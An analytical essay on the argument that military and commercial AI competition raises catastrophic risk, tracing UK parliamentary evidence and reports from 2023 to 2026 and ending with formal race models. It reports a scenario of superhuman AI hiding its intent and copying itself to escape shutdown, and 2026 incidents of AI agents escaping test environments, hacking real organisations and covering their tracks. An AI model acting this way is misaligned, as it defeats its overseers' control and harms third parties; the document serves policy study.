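# Does Military AI Competition Raise the Risk of Catastrophe? The Arms-Race Argument in UK Parliamentary Evidence

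## The warning given to MPs in 2023 and the terms it uses

According to the arms-race argument about artificial intelligence (AI), states and companies are competing so hard to build the most capable systems that they neglect safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. MPs heard a full version of this argument on 25 January 2023, at the first public session of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT two months earlier.

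The witness Maike Osborne made the argument. She is professor of machine learning at Oxford and co-founder of the AI firm Mind Foundry. The committee's transcript lists her as Michael Osborne, but *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee* (Mumby, 2023), on the website of her Oxford college, Exeter, uses the name Maike. Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student who works on the dangers of AI more capable than people, was on the panel with her.

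A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that takes evidence, questions ministers and publishes reports. Its members come from several parties and must be backbenchers, which excludes ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. An inquiry usually starts with a call for written evidence, which anyone may send. The committee then invites some people to give oral evidence by answering questions, normally in public. At the end it usually publishes a report with recommendations, but it cannot require anyone to act on them, according to House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* says the government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, though it often takes longer. In this inquiry, the committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023, the government replied eleven weeks later, on 16 November,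 and the final report followed in May 2024, by the dates in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. By the time of the interim report, House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee had been renamed, had received more than 100 written submissions (two of them from Cohen and Osborne) and had heard oral evidence from 24 people. The people who gave evidence were expressing their own opinions. The committee gives its views in its reports, and the government, which is a separate body, gives its views in its replies.

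### Osborne's argument

Osborne brought up arms races after Tracey Crouch MP asked whether anyone knew when "transformative AI" would arrive and the chair, Greg Clark, asked for a definition of the term. Osborne replied that it could mean many things, perhaps even ChatGPT, and then raised a concern about competition between technology firms. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Osborne telling MPs that Google had called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and had said publicly that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in releasing AI tools, because of competition from OpenAI. Osborne added that the big technology firms thought AI so valuable that they were "willing to throw away some of the safeguards" they had kept until then.

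Aaron Bell MP later asked her which factor mattered most to the future of AI. She chose regulation, and said it had to prevent arms races. She thought one was already under way, both between the United States and China and among the technology firms, with a willingness to discard caution and "just race as fast as possible". She wanted governments to try to gain time and to adopt the precautionary principle, which means acting against a grave danger before the proof is complete.

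With a premise that she supplied a moment later, in answer to Clark, the argument comes to this:

1. Whoever first masters a particular AI technology may gain an enormous advantage, military or commercial.
2. The United States and China, and the leading technology firms, are therefore trying to get there first.
3. Safeguards slow a competitor down, so competitors under this pressure drop them.
4. The technology is dangerous enough that dropping them could do enormous harm, up to the death of everyone.
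5. So the race itself adds to the danger, and governments should stop it or slow it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Osborne did not explain the mechanism behind it, but it is familiar. A firm that tests a product for six months while its rival tests for one will reach the market later and may lose it. Each firm then has a reason to cut its own testing, even if all of them would prefer that everybody tested for six months. This is usually called a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safeguards one after another to avoid falling behind. Researchers have built formal models of it. Computer Weekly used the phrase in the headline of its report on the session, *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*.

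Osborne gave MPs only one example of premise 3, Google, and it needs some correction. The story came from the *New York Times*, whose report Deccan Herald reprinted as *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin for AI*. Page and Brin had held several meetings with executives at the invitation of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. But Google had not announced any plans to take on more risk; the newspaper had seen them in an internal slide presentation. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, quotes the passage containing the word "recalibrate" and a description of a "Green Lane" process that pushed employees who reviewed products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster.

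Osborne's slip about publicity doesn't weaken her argument, since a company's private plans are, if anything, better evidence of its intentions than its press releases. In the slides, Google listed accuracy and safety among the priorities for its planned search chatbot. For other products, it would only try to curb hate, toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them. The main risks it listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust. So a rival's product did lead a very large company to plan for less care, as premise 3 predicts, but that care concerned false or offensive text. The slides are weak evidence that the same company would relax its precautions against something that could kill people in large numbers.

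Osborne discussed this herself in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, where she said her concern was that cutting corners on such a powerful technology could harm society at large. She was not troubled by the prospect of one firm beating another, since firms have always competed. She said Google's looser restrictions had already hurt the company, because a demonstration of its chatbot Bard went wrong and wiped a great deal of value off its shares. She thought it was only a matter of time before similar mistakes did wider damage. She also pointed to harms AI had already done, such as wrongful arrests and people being denied welfare benefits, though she did not trace these to competition between firms. A firm that loses money through its own haste, as Google did, has a reason to slow down. The argument is stronger where the harm falls on people who are neither the firm's customers nor its shareholders,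 because then a careless firm may lose nothing.

### Is "arms race" a metaphor?

Clark said that "arms race" was a metaphor and asked Osborne what she literally meant by it. She answered that it was "quite literally an arms race", because AI is a military technology that can control drones much more effectively and recognise things in satellite images. She said the state that masters such a technology first may have enormous strategic advantages. She added that being first brought similar advantages in civilian uses, where a really sophisticated AI might eliminate a company's competition, and that it would be worrying if the AI went on to eliminate all human life.

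Political scientists ask for more than that before they call something an arms race. Samuel Huntington, in a 1958 essay that later writers on the subject still start from, defined one as a progressive and competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Put more simply, two or more rivals build up military capability quickly, each in response to the other. Osborne's answer has two elements, the military usefulness of the technology ("AI is a military technology") and the reward for being first, and neither is part of the definition. Armies also find lorries and weather forecasts useful, without being in an arms race over them. The term would apply literally if the United States were buying or fielding more military AI because China is, and China because the United States is. Evidence of this may well exist, but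 Osborne did not offer any to the committee.

Her reply also runs together three competitions that have different competitors and different prizes.

Armed forces compete to field AI in drones, intelligence analysis and weapons. This is the competition that Huntington's definition could fit without changes. One product of it is the autonomous weapon system, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. "Military AI" is a broader term that also includes software that isn't an autonomous weapon, such as a program that picks out vehicles in satellite images for a human analyst.

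States also compete to have the most capable AI, whoever builds it and whatever it is for. They use money, talent and industrial policy, and hope for economic gains as much as military ones. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth, whom Computer Weekly quoted in its report on the session, called this "AI nationalism" and predicted that governments would support national champions and block foreign takeovers. Calling this competition an arms race already stretches the term, because national champions are companies rather than weapons.

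Finally, companies compete for customers. In January 2023, ChatGPT threatened Google's $149 billion search business, and no weapons were involved. At the committee's next session, on 22 February, Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, told MPs that the company would not develop technology for use in weapons, which was its policy at the time. Her statement is in the second transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clark was therefore right that "arms race" is a metaphor when it describes competition between companies.

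The three competitions do intensify one another. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK told MPs that the same facial recognition technology can find a cancer in a scan, a missing child or a military target. A company that builds a better general-purpose model for commercial reasons may also give its government a better military tool, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to avoid restricting its companies. But evidence about one competition may not apply to another. The Google slides are relevant to how companies behave when a rival surprises them, but not to whether the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army tests its systems less thoroughly than it used to. Osborne gave MPs no example of a government lowering a safeguard.

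The phrase is loose enough that people draw opposite lessons from it. At that same February session Bell, who was chairing, asked Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer of BT Group and a member of the government's advisory AI Council, whether there was an arms race in AI. Joseph said there was a "massive" one, which had been going on for ten or twenty years. He meant that large American and Chinese technology companies were buying start-ups and investing in their own expertise. He worried that Britain might be left behind, and wanted national investment in large language models, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT. Within a month, the committee had heard one witness argue that governments should slow the AI arms race and another that Britain should speed up to compete in it.

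### Two routes to catastrophe

Osborne's fourth premise concerns catastrophic risk, which is the chance of an event that kills people on a vast scale or permanently ends human control of events. Parliamentary documents also often refer to "existential" risk, the narrower danger that humanity dies out or never recovers. Witnesses usually attach these risks to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models count as frontier AI therefore changes, and the model behind ChatGPT in January 2023 did then but does not now. A UK government paper on scenarios for AI in 2030 concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, and added that many experts thought it highly unlikely.

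The 2023 warning was mostly about loss of control, one of two quite different ways in which a race could end in catastrophe. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. To explain how this might happen, Cohen told MPs that developers train many systems much as people train a dog, by rewarding the behaviour they want. This works while the dog can get treats only by obeying, but if it finds the cupboard, it can help itself. Similarly, a system far more capable than people could seize control of whatever delivers its reward. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for human beings. Cohen was describing AI that is better than people at pretty much any task, which he called superhuman AI and others call superintelligence. He thought that systems that only predict, or that imitate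 people, would not behave this way, and that regulation could single out the dangerous designs.

Some MPs were unpersuaded. Bell compared the worry to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at both, and only the fear about CERN had gone away. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not simply pull the plug. Cohen answered that a system much cleverer than its operators would avoid alarming them while they could still do so, and might begin by getting onto the internet and copying itself to another machine. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment in the summer of 2026, went online, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to cover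 their tracks. The incident was not a catastrophe and the agents were not superintelligent, but they did several of the things Metcalfe had doubted, so the scenario looks less unrealistic now.

Official language has moved in the same direction. In a Lords debate in January 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a speaker quoted the government's AI Security Institute on the possibility, in a worst case, of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". A minister, Kanishka Narayan, had acknowledged this possibility the month before in a written answer, included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

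The other route is war, which the committee heard about mainly in writing. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, sent in a submission that the interim report summarised. Their scenarios included new biological or chemical weapons, the undermining of nuclear deterrence, and unintended escalation. Escalation means that a conflict becomes more violent or wider in scope, whether by intention or by accident. An AI system could contribute to it while doing exactly what its operators had asked, for instance by reporting an attack so quickly that commanders respond before anyone has checked the report.

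Competition affects the risks of losing control of AI and of war differently. Loss of control becomes more likely when a developer rushes to release or rely on a system that nobody has tested properly, and it makes little difference whether the developer is racing a foreign army or a rival search engine. Haste by armed forces also matters for the risk of war, but so does the rivalry itself, because two states that tested every weapon thoroughly could still frighten each other into fighting. The incentives differ too. Cohen compared dangerous AI to a button on Mars that promises dominance and kills everyone, which fits loss of control, where the winner dies with the rest, much better than it fits a weapon that works. Osborne's reply to Clark moved from war to loss of control in a few sentences, starting with drones and ending with the elimination of all human life by a technology built for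 civilian use. Accepting that the United States and China are in a military arms race does not yet give a reader a reason to expect that outcome, and a reader who doubts there is such a race could still accept the warning about the companies.

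## How British committees and ministers have responded

Parliamentary committees have mostly considered the two parts of Osborne's argument, rivalry between states and the danger of a catastrophe, separately. Those that study AI safety have examined the danger but written little about rivalry, while those that study defence have treated rivalry mostly as a reason for Britain to move faster and written little about catastrophe. One inquiry, in the House of Lords in 2023, considered both. Its report came closer than any other committee's to finding that military competition makes a catastrophe more likely, but it did not make that finding.

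### The "existential challenge" of 2023

In its interim report of August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges that AI poses for governments. The last was the "existential challenge". The committee described it cautiously, saying that some people think AI is a major threat to human life and that, if they might be right, national security needs protecting.

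The committee's seven paragraphs on existential risk (82 to 88) consist almost entirely of other people's opinions. Ian Hogarth, who by then chaired the government's AI taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" might destroy the human race. Matt Clifford, who advised the government on AI, had said that within two years models might be dangerous enough to kill many people. On the other side, Joelle Pineau of Meta complained that talk of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a person can) left no room to discuss anything else. The committee wrote that people disagreed about whether the danger was realistic, but did not say whom it believed.

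These paragraphs cite both Osborne and Cohen but omit most of what they said about racing. The committee cited Osborne's views that the predictions could come true and that the international rules on nuclear weapons offered a template. It left out the claim that the United States and China were already in an arms race, and the premise that competitors drop their safeguards. It kept Cohen's example of a button on Mars, which nobody would race to press if everyone knew what it did. The committee's only comment was a doubt about the remedy: reaching such an understanding, with inspections like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, would be hard. It also quoted Adrian Joseph of BT on the "race" among technology companies, but in the chapter on AI's benefits, before it discussed medicine and education.

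The committee also quoted the government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which described the existential risks from AGI as "high impact but low probability". That description settles little, because a small chance of an enormous loss can deserve more attention than a large chance of a modest one. The description also implies that the probability is fixed, like the chance of an asteroid strike. Osborne argued that it depends on how developers behave, and that competition makes them behave worse. A minister who accepted this would want to know what was raising the probability, but the committee did not press the point. It asked the government to address all twelve challenges, including existential risk and copyright, in the same way, through policy at home and engagement abroad.

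It was firmer about legislation. It wanted a tightly focused AI Bill in the next session of Parliament, partly because the European Union and the United States might otherwise set the rules that everyone followed. It wanted Britain to invite as many countries as possible to the AI safety summit it was about to host. It also wanted a separate forum in which like-minded democracies could protect one another against states that would use AI against them. A country can sensibly use a broad summit to address shared dangers and a smaller forum to contend with rivals, though Beijing might see the forum as another reason to develop AI faster.

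### The Lords report on weapons, and the ministry's reply

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee ran from February to November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). It was a special inquiry committee, set up to examine one subject and then disband. Lord Lisvane chaired its 13 members, who questioned witnesses and visited Cambridge and Scotland. In PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*, he predicted that companies might start offering armed forces systems they had already built instead of waiting for orders.

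One witness, former National Security Adviser Lord Sedwill, did not expect AI to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had, but he called it the future of defence capability and wanted Britain at the forefront. Another witness, in a transcript published by UK Parliament, mentioned an "AI arms race dynamic" while discussing how people's perception of risks affects how they evaluate them.

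The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December. Most of it concerns autonomous weapon systems, but the most relevant passage covers nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack and decides on and orders nuclear use. In its own summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee accepted that AI could make these systems more effective but warned that using AI in them has "the potential to spur arms races", or to make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, deliberately or by accident. It was concerned that commanders would have less time to decide and might misunderstand each other, that someone might hack the AI or tamper with its training data, and that a commander might mistake a statistical guess for a fact. The committee thought the outcomes could be catastrophic.

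The committee itself wrote about arms races and catastrophe in the same paragraph, but it did not connect them as Osborne had. Osborne argued that a race causes carelessness, which ends in disaster. In the committee's summary, the technology comes first and a race is one of its possible effects, presumably because a state that sees its rival speeding up nuclear decisions will want to speed up its own. The catastrophe comes from crises, hackers and misread outputs. The two arguments could plausibly form a loop, in which AI in nuclear command starts a race and the race then brings badly tested AI into nuclear command, but the committee did not make that argument in its summary.

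The committee's 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations, which the government had to answer, also do not mention an arms race. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), published that February, reprints them all. The recommendation on nuclear command asks the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its stated reasons are the flaws of current AI systems and the risk of escalation.

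The ministry neither accepted nor rejected a prohibition. It repeated a public commitment to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same. This is much narrower than the prohibition the committee wanted, which would keep AI out of the sensors and communications as well as the decision. Under the commitment, AI could analyse the radar data and recommend a response, so long as a politician gave the order. The commitment addresses the risk of a machine launching missiles by itself but not the committee's worry about the time available to decide, since a prime minister with a few minutes to act on a mistaken warning would still be in political control.

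The ministry gave a fuller answer on escalation. The committee had accepted that AI could strengthen deterrence but told the government not to use autonomous weapons in ways that might unintentionally raise the risk of escalation. The ministry replied that work was under way across government to understand how miscommunication might lead to inadvertent escalation at times of tension, and that Britain was working with international partners to address potentially destabilising effects.

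The committee had also called for an international agreement prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The ministry considered the existing law sufficient and preferred to continue discussions in the existing group of government experts on the subject. But the campaign group Drone Wars suggested in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that pressure from the committee may have influenced Britain's decision, the month before the report, to support a United Nations resolution on the challenges such weapons raise.

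The phrase "arms race" does not appear in the ministry's own answers either, but the ministry did cite competition as a reason for refusing to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon system. The committee had proposed one after finding it surprising that Britain had none. The ministry feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while they pursued unsafe systems themselves.

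The ministry's refusal comes closer to an example of a government lowering a safeguard because of a rival than anything Osborne told MPs, but it is still weak evidence that competitors drop their safeguards. The ministry rejected a possible future limit and kept its existing ones, including its commitments to human control and rigorous testing. It also objected, for a reason unrelated to rivals, that the proposed definition was based on what a system could do and might have covered systems whose operators never let them act autonomously.

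The committee had asked for annual figures for defence spending on AI, because without them nobody could compare Britain's spending with other countries'. The ministry answered that authoritative figures would be extremely hard to produce, since AI is one component of larger systems, as it is in a smartphone. This difficulty is real, and it means that nobody can tell from a published budget whether Britain is spending more because its rivals are, which is the defining feature of an arms race.

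When peers debated the report in April 2024, one committee member thanked the government for the AI summit at Bletchley Park the previous November, where 28 nations and the leading companies committed to safety. But the member understood that weapon systems "were not part of the conversation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). The ministry considered the Bletchley principles well aligned with its own approach and promised to look at applying them more explicitly.

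### 2024 and 2025

Other committees were less worried about catastrophe. Early in 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models and judged the government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" to be exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. It wanted more attention to nearer dangers such as cyber attacks. The race it described was commercial. According to a summary by the lawyers' society SCL, the committee found that a few firms were spending billions to dominate the market, and might end up controlling a critical technology and capturing their regulators. The peers wanted Britain to promote competition and pursue its opportunities so that it kept pace with its competitors.

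The Commons science committee finished its inquiry that May, just before a general election. In its final report, *Governance of AI*, it urged the government to raise public trust in AI in the short term. The committee believed that AI could deliver on its promise if the public trusted it. The government had confirmed that it would keep the approach in its 2023 white paper, in which existing regulators apply five broad principles.

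The Defence Committee then published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025. An earlier group of MPs had gathered the evidence from 22 written submissions and three sessions with academics, a retired air marshal, ministry officials and defence firms such as Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin UK. Those MPs did not ask about the safety or accountability of lethal AI because they did not want to duplicate the Lords' work, so the committee left those questions out.

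The committee examined whether Britain could build and field military AI quickly enough. It wrote that both sides were using AI in Ukraine, and that British defence had to react or risk ceding military advantage to its adversaries. It noted that the American and Chinese governments each spend more than four times as much on AI as the British government does. It told the ministry to become more comfortable with risk-taking and rapid development. Osborne had described this pressure as the source of the danger. The committee may have meant financial and commercial risks more than physical ones, since its complaints were largely about slow procurement and suppliers who could not get security clearance, but it still recommended speed in a report that had set safety aside.

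The Defence Committee could leave safety to the Lords because a Lords committee had produced a long and careful report. But that committee had disbanded at the end of 2023, so it could not revisit the subject when the technology changed.

### 2026: agents that overstepped, and a proposed ban

In early 2026 the government's position had hardly moved. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026) records a Lords exchange in February in which the government undertook to legislate where necessary, but carefully, so as not to stifle innovation or make Britain less competitive. MPs spoke freely of a race, but in an economic sense. Opening an inquiry into AI and the workforce, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee described a "frontier AI race" to build and control the most advanced systems, probably dominated by the United States and China, and then turned to computing power, talent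 and investment. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reports that the Commons science committee was worried about dependence. The United States had restricted access to some models, and MPs concluded that Britain had to protect its technological sovereignty.

In a Lords debate in June, Baroness Helic, a Conservative, said that autonomous weapons might be as significant a threshold as nuclear arms while being cheap and hard to contain, according to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026). She pressed the government on what it was doing about international controls.

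Two incidents in July changed the discussion. Both involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the first, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from their test environment. The second happened at the government's AI Security Institute, which was measuring how well agents could hack. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data transfers and shut the activity down within about an hour. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that some agents had by then taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

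The institute's incident is evidence against the view that racing is the main thing that makes AI dangerous. The institute has no product to launch and no rival to beat, yet it lost control of its agents for an hour. It had deliberately made the test conditions permissive, with access to the open internet, but the agents still went further than it intended. Competition may well add to the risk of losing control of AI, but it is evidently not the only cause.

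On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, asking for an update on the OpenAI incident among other matters (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had attended Cabinet since July, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and raised the post's status. On 7 September a minister issued a written statement on AI agents exceeding their instructions.

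The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. They included 15 former ministers, Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from all the main parties, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories called superintelligence a "national and international security threat" and wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

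The government said the bill was not the right approach, which probably ended its chances of becoming law. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help. The letter is a political statement, and its signatories, unlike a committee, had taken no evidence. They went further than Osborne, who in 2023 had asked for regulation and time. A British ban could hardly slow a race led by American and Chinese companies, which is presumably why the signatories also asked for an international agreement.

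Three days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee of MPs and peers had received over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence for both developers and deployers of AI. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and redress, and mentioned the Lords weapons inquiry as related work by others.

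One of the committee's findings is still relevant to racing. It concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A developer who can do this loses little by skipping a test and saves the time it would have taken. Moving the liability back would make rushing more expensive for every developer who sells in Britain, without anyone first having to decide whether there was a race.

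Ministers had at least changed their tone. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that it was considering the full range of interventions. In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence, under a Conservative government, had said its priority was to maximise Britain's military capability, within the law. The two statements come from different departments and governments, and can both be true. Neither offers much guidance on the case Osborne had in mind, where engineers could have a weapon ready sooner by testing it less.

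### *Guardrails for growth* and the prime minister's answer

Byrne's committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, began taking evidence on AI safety on 13 October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who had left over safety concerns, and put what they said to representatives of the large developers. Afterwards, in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne spoke of warnings about "the catastrophic risks that lie ahead".

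The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The committee wrote that the most capable models are advancing faster than our ability to manage their risks, and it found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about an incident. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company has no obligation to act. The committee wanted legal powers of access, evidence of safety before release, controls on how companies use models internally, and a power to stop a deployment.

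Anyone who accepted Osborne's third premise would want much the same. If competition tempts companies to drop safeguards, voluntary safeguards will fail when the pressure is greatest, and a rule that binds every company removes the reward for dropping one. But the committee reached its conclusion without that premise. In its summary, it attributes the danger to the speed of the technology, the recent incidents and the lack of a law, and does not mention rivalry. It mentions China in the opening chapter because Chinese developers release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can easily control afterwards.

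The committee also took a different view of safeguards from Osborne, who assumed that they slow a competitor down. The MPs argued that Britain will gain the full benefits of AI only if people trust it, so safety helps growth. They thought Britain could even make money by exporting its expertise in testing. This is the strongest answer to the race-to-the-bottom argument in any of the reports. It is probably right for ordinary products, because a bank that has heard of AI agents breaking into other people's systems will hesitate to install one. It works less well for loss of control or war, because customers can punish a company only for harms they notice and survive, and an army does not need its enemy to trust its AI.

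*Guardrails for growth* deals mainly with domestic measures. Its chapter on Britain's international leadership is two pages long. The committee deferred most of that subject by asking for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure in 2027. But the committee itself says that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond the reach of British law. The domestic powers it wants would therefore do little about a race between those two countries.

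The government's formal reply is not due until January, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a first answer on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him before a committee of MPs. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him. The institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. In August 2023 the Commons science committee had told its readers not to think of AI as something that creates machines capable of self-improvement. The institute also believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

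Burnham had also been talking to the leading companies, and reported that some people there thought somebody needed to intervene: "Even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating". We would expect this if Osborne was right, because companies that would each prefer a slower pace, but dare not slow down alone, will ask someone else to slow them all. But the report is second-hand, and Burnham did not say competition was the cause. A leading company may also want rules because they are harder on its smaller rivals, which is close to the Lords' concern when they warned about regulatory capture in 2024.

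Burnham then offered four principles for international discussion. People should keep control of AI at every level, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be a force for good. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the government will have to persuade the United States and China. The principles do not mention armed forces, which have their own reasons for secrecy and would be reluctant to let foreign experts inspect their systems. Burnham also said that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of "good actors" and keep them from bad ones. That rule is sensible for keeping models away from criminals, but it gives rival states no way to settle which of them is the good actor, since each will claim to be.

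## The view that racing makes developers take less care

Osborne's premise that competitors drop their safeguards rests on the fact that testing takes time, and a developer in a race has little to spare. Economists and philosophers have built a fuller explanation on this, which holds even if every developer is sensible and well informed. Testing lowers the chance of an accident, but if the accident would be big enough to hurt everyone, most of the benefit of avoiding it goes to other people. Because the developer bears the whole delay but gets only part of the benefit, it will choose less caution than everyone together would want.

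*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes racing as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate risk, meaning that it makes every other risk from AI more likely and more severe.

### Racing to the precipice

Most later papers on AI races start from a short model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because the model assumes that precautions hold a team back. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference,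 since they never build their AI.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the next best by *D*. The leader would like to be as safe as it can, because a victory that ends in disaster is worth nothing to it. Its problem is the follower. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going just below *s* − *D*. The follower would then win with an AI that works with probability *s* − *D*, so undercutting is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it stands aside instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome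 at 1 − *e*, so standing aside is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting is therefore tempting when

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can afford safety of *D*/*e* and no more, or total safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or above.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as standing aside (half of 0.4). If the leader tried for a safety of 0.5, the follower could win at 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by standing aside. If the enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, although the technology and the lead are unchanged. The leader wins in both cases, but it takes these risks because the follower would otherwise cut its own safety and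 win. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

The paper's best-known result concerns information. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. Let capabilities be spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *m*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *m*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds the same tiny amount of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *m*/(*en*). The other two cases, where teams know only their own capability or know everyone's, need longer calculations. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

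| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. A team that knows neither has less reason to do either. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the conditions. Knowing everyone's is safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

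More teams usually mean more danger, because each is less likely to win by being careful. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and the more teams there are, the less likely the strongest is to be weak enough to do so.

### What the models of 2026 add

In the 2013 model each team decides once. Real developers can change their pace from month to month and watch their rivals, which could make restraint possible because a firm may slow down if it expects its rival to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. The firms face a risk of disaster only when the best AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and a disaster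 would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

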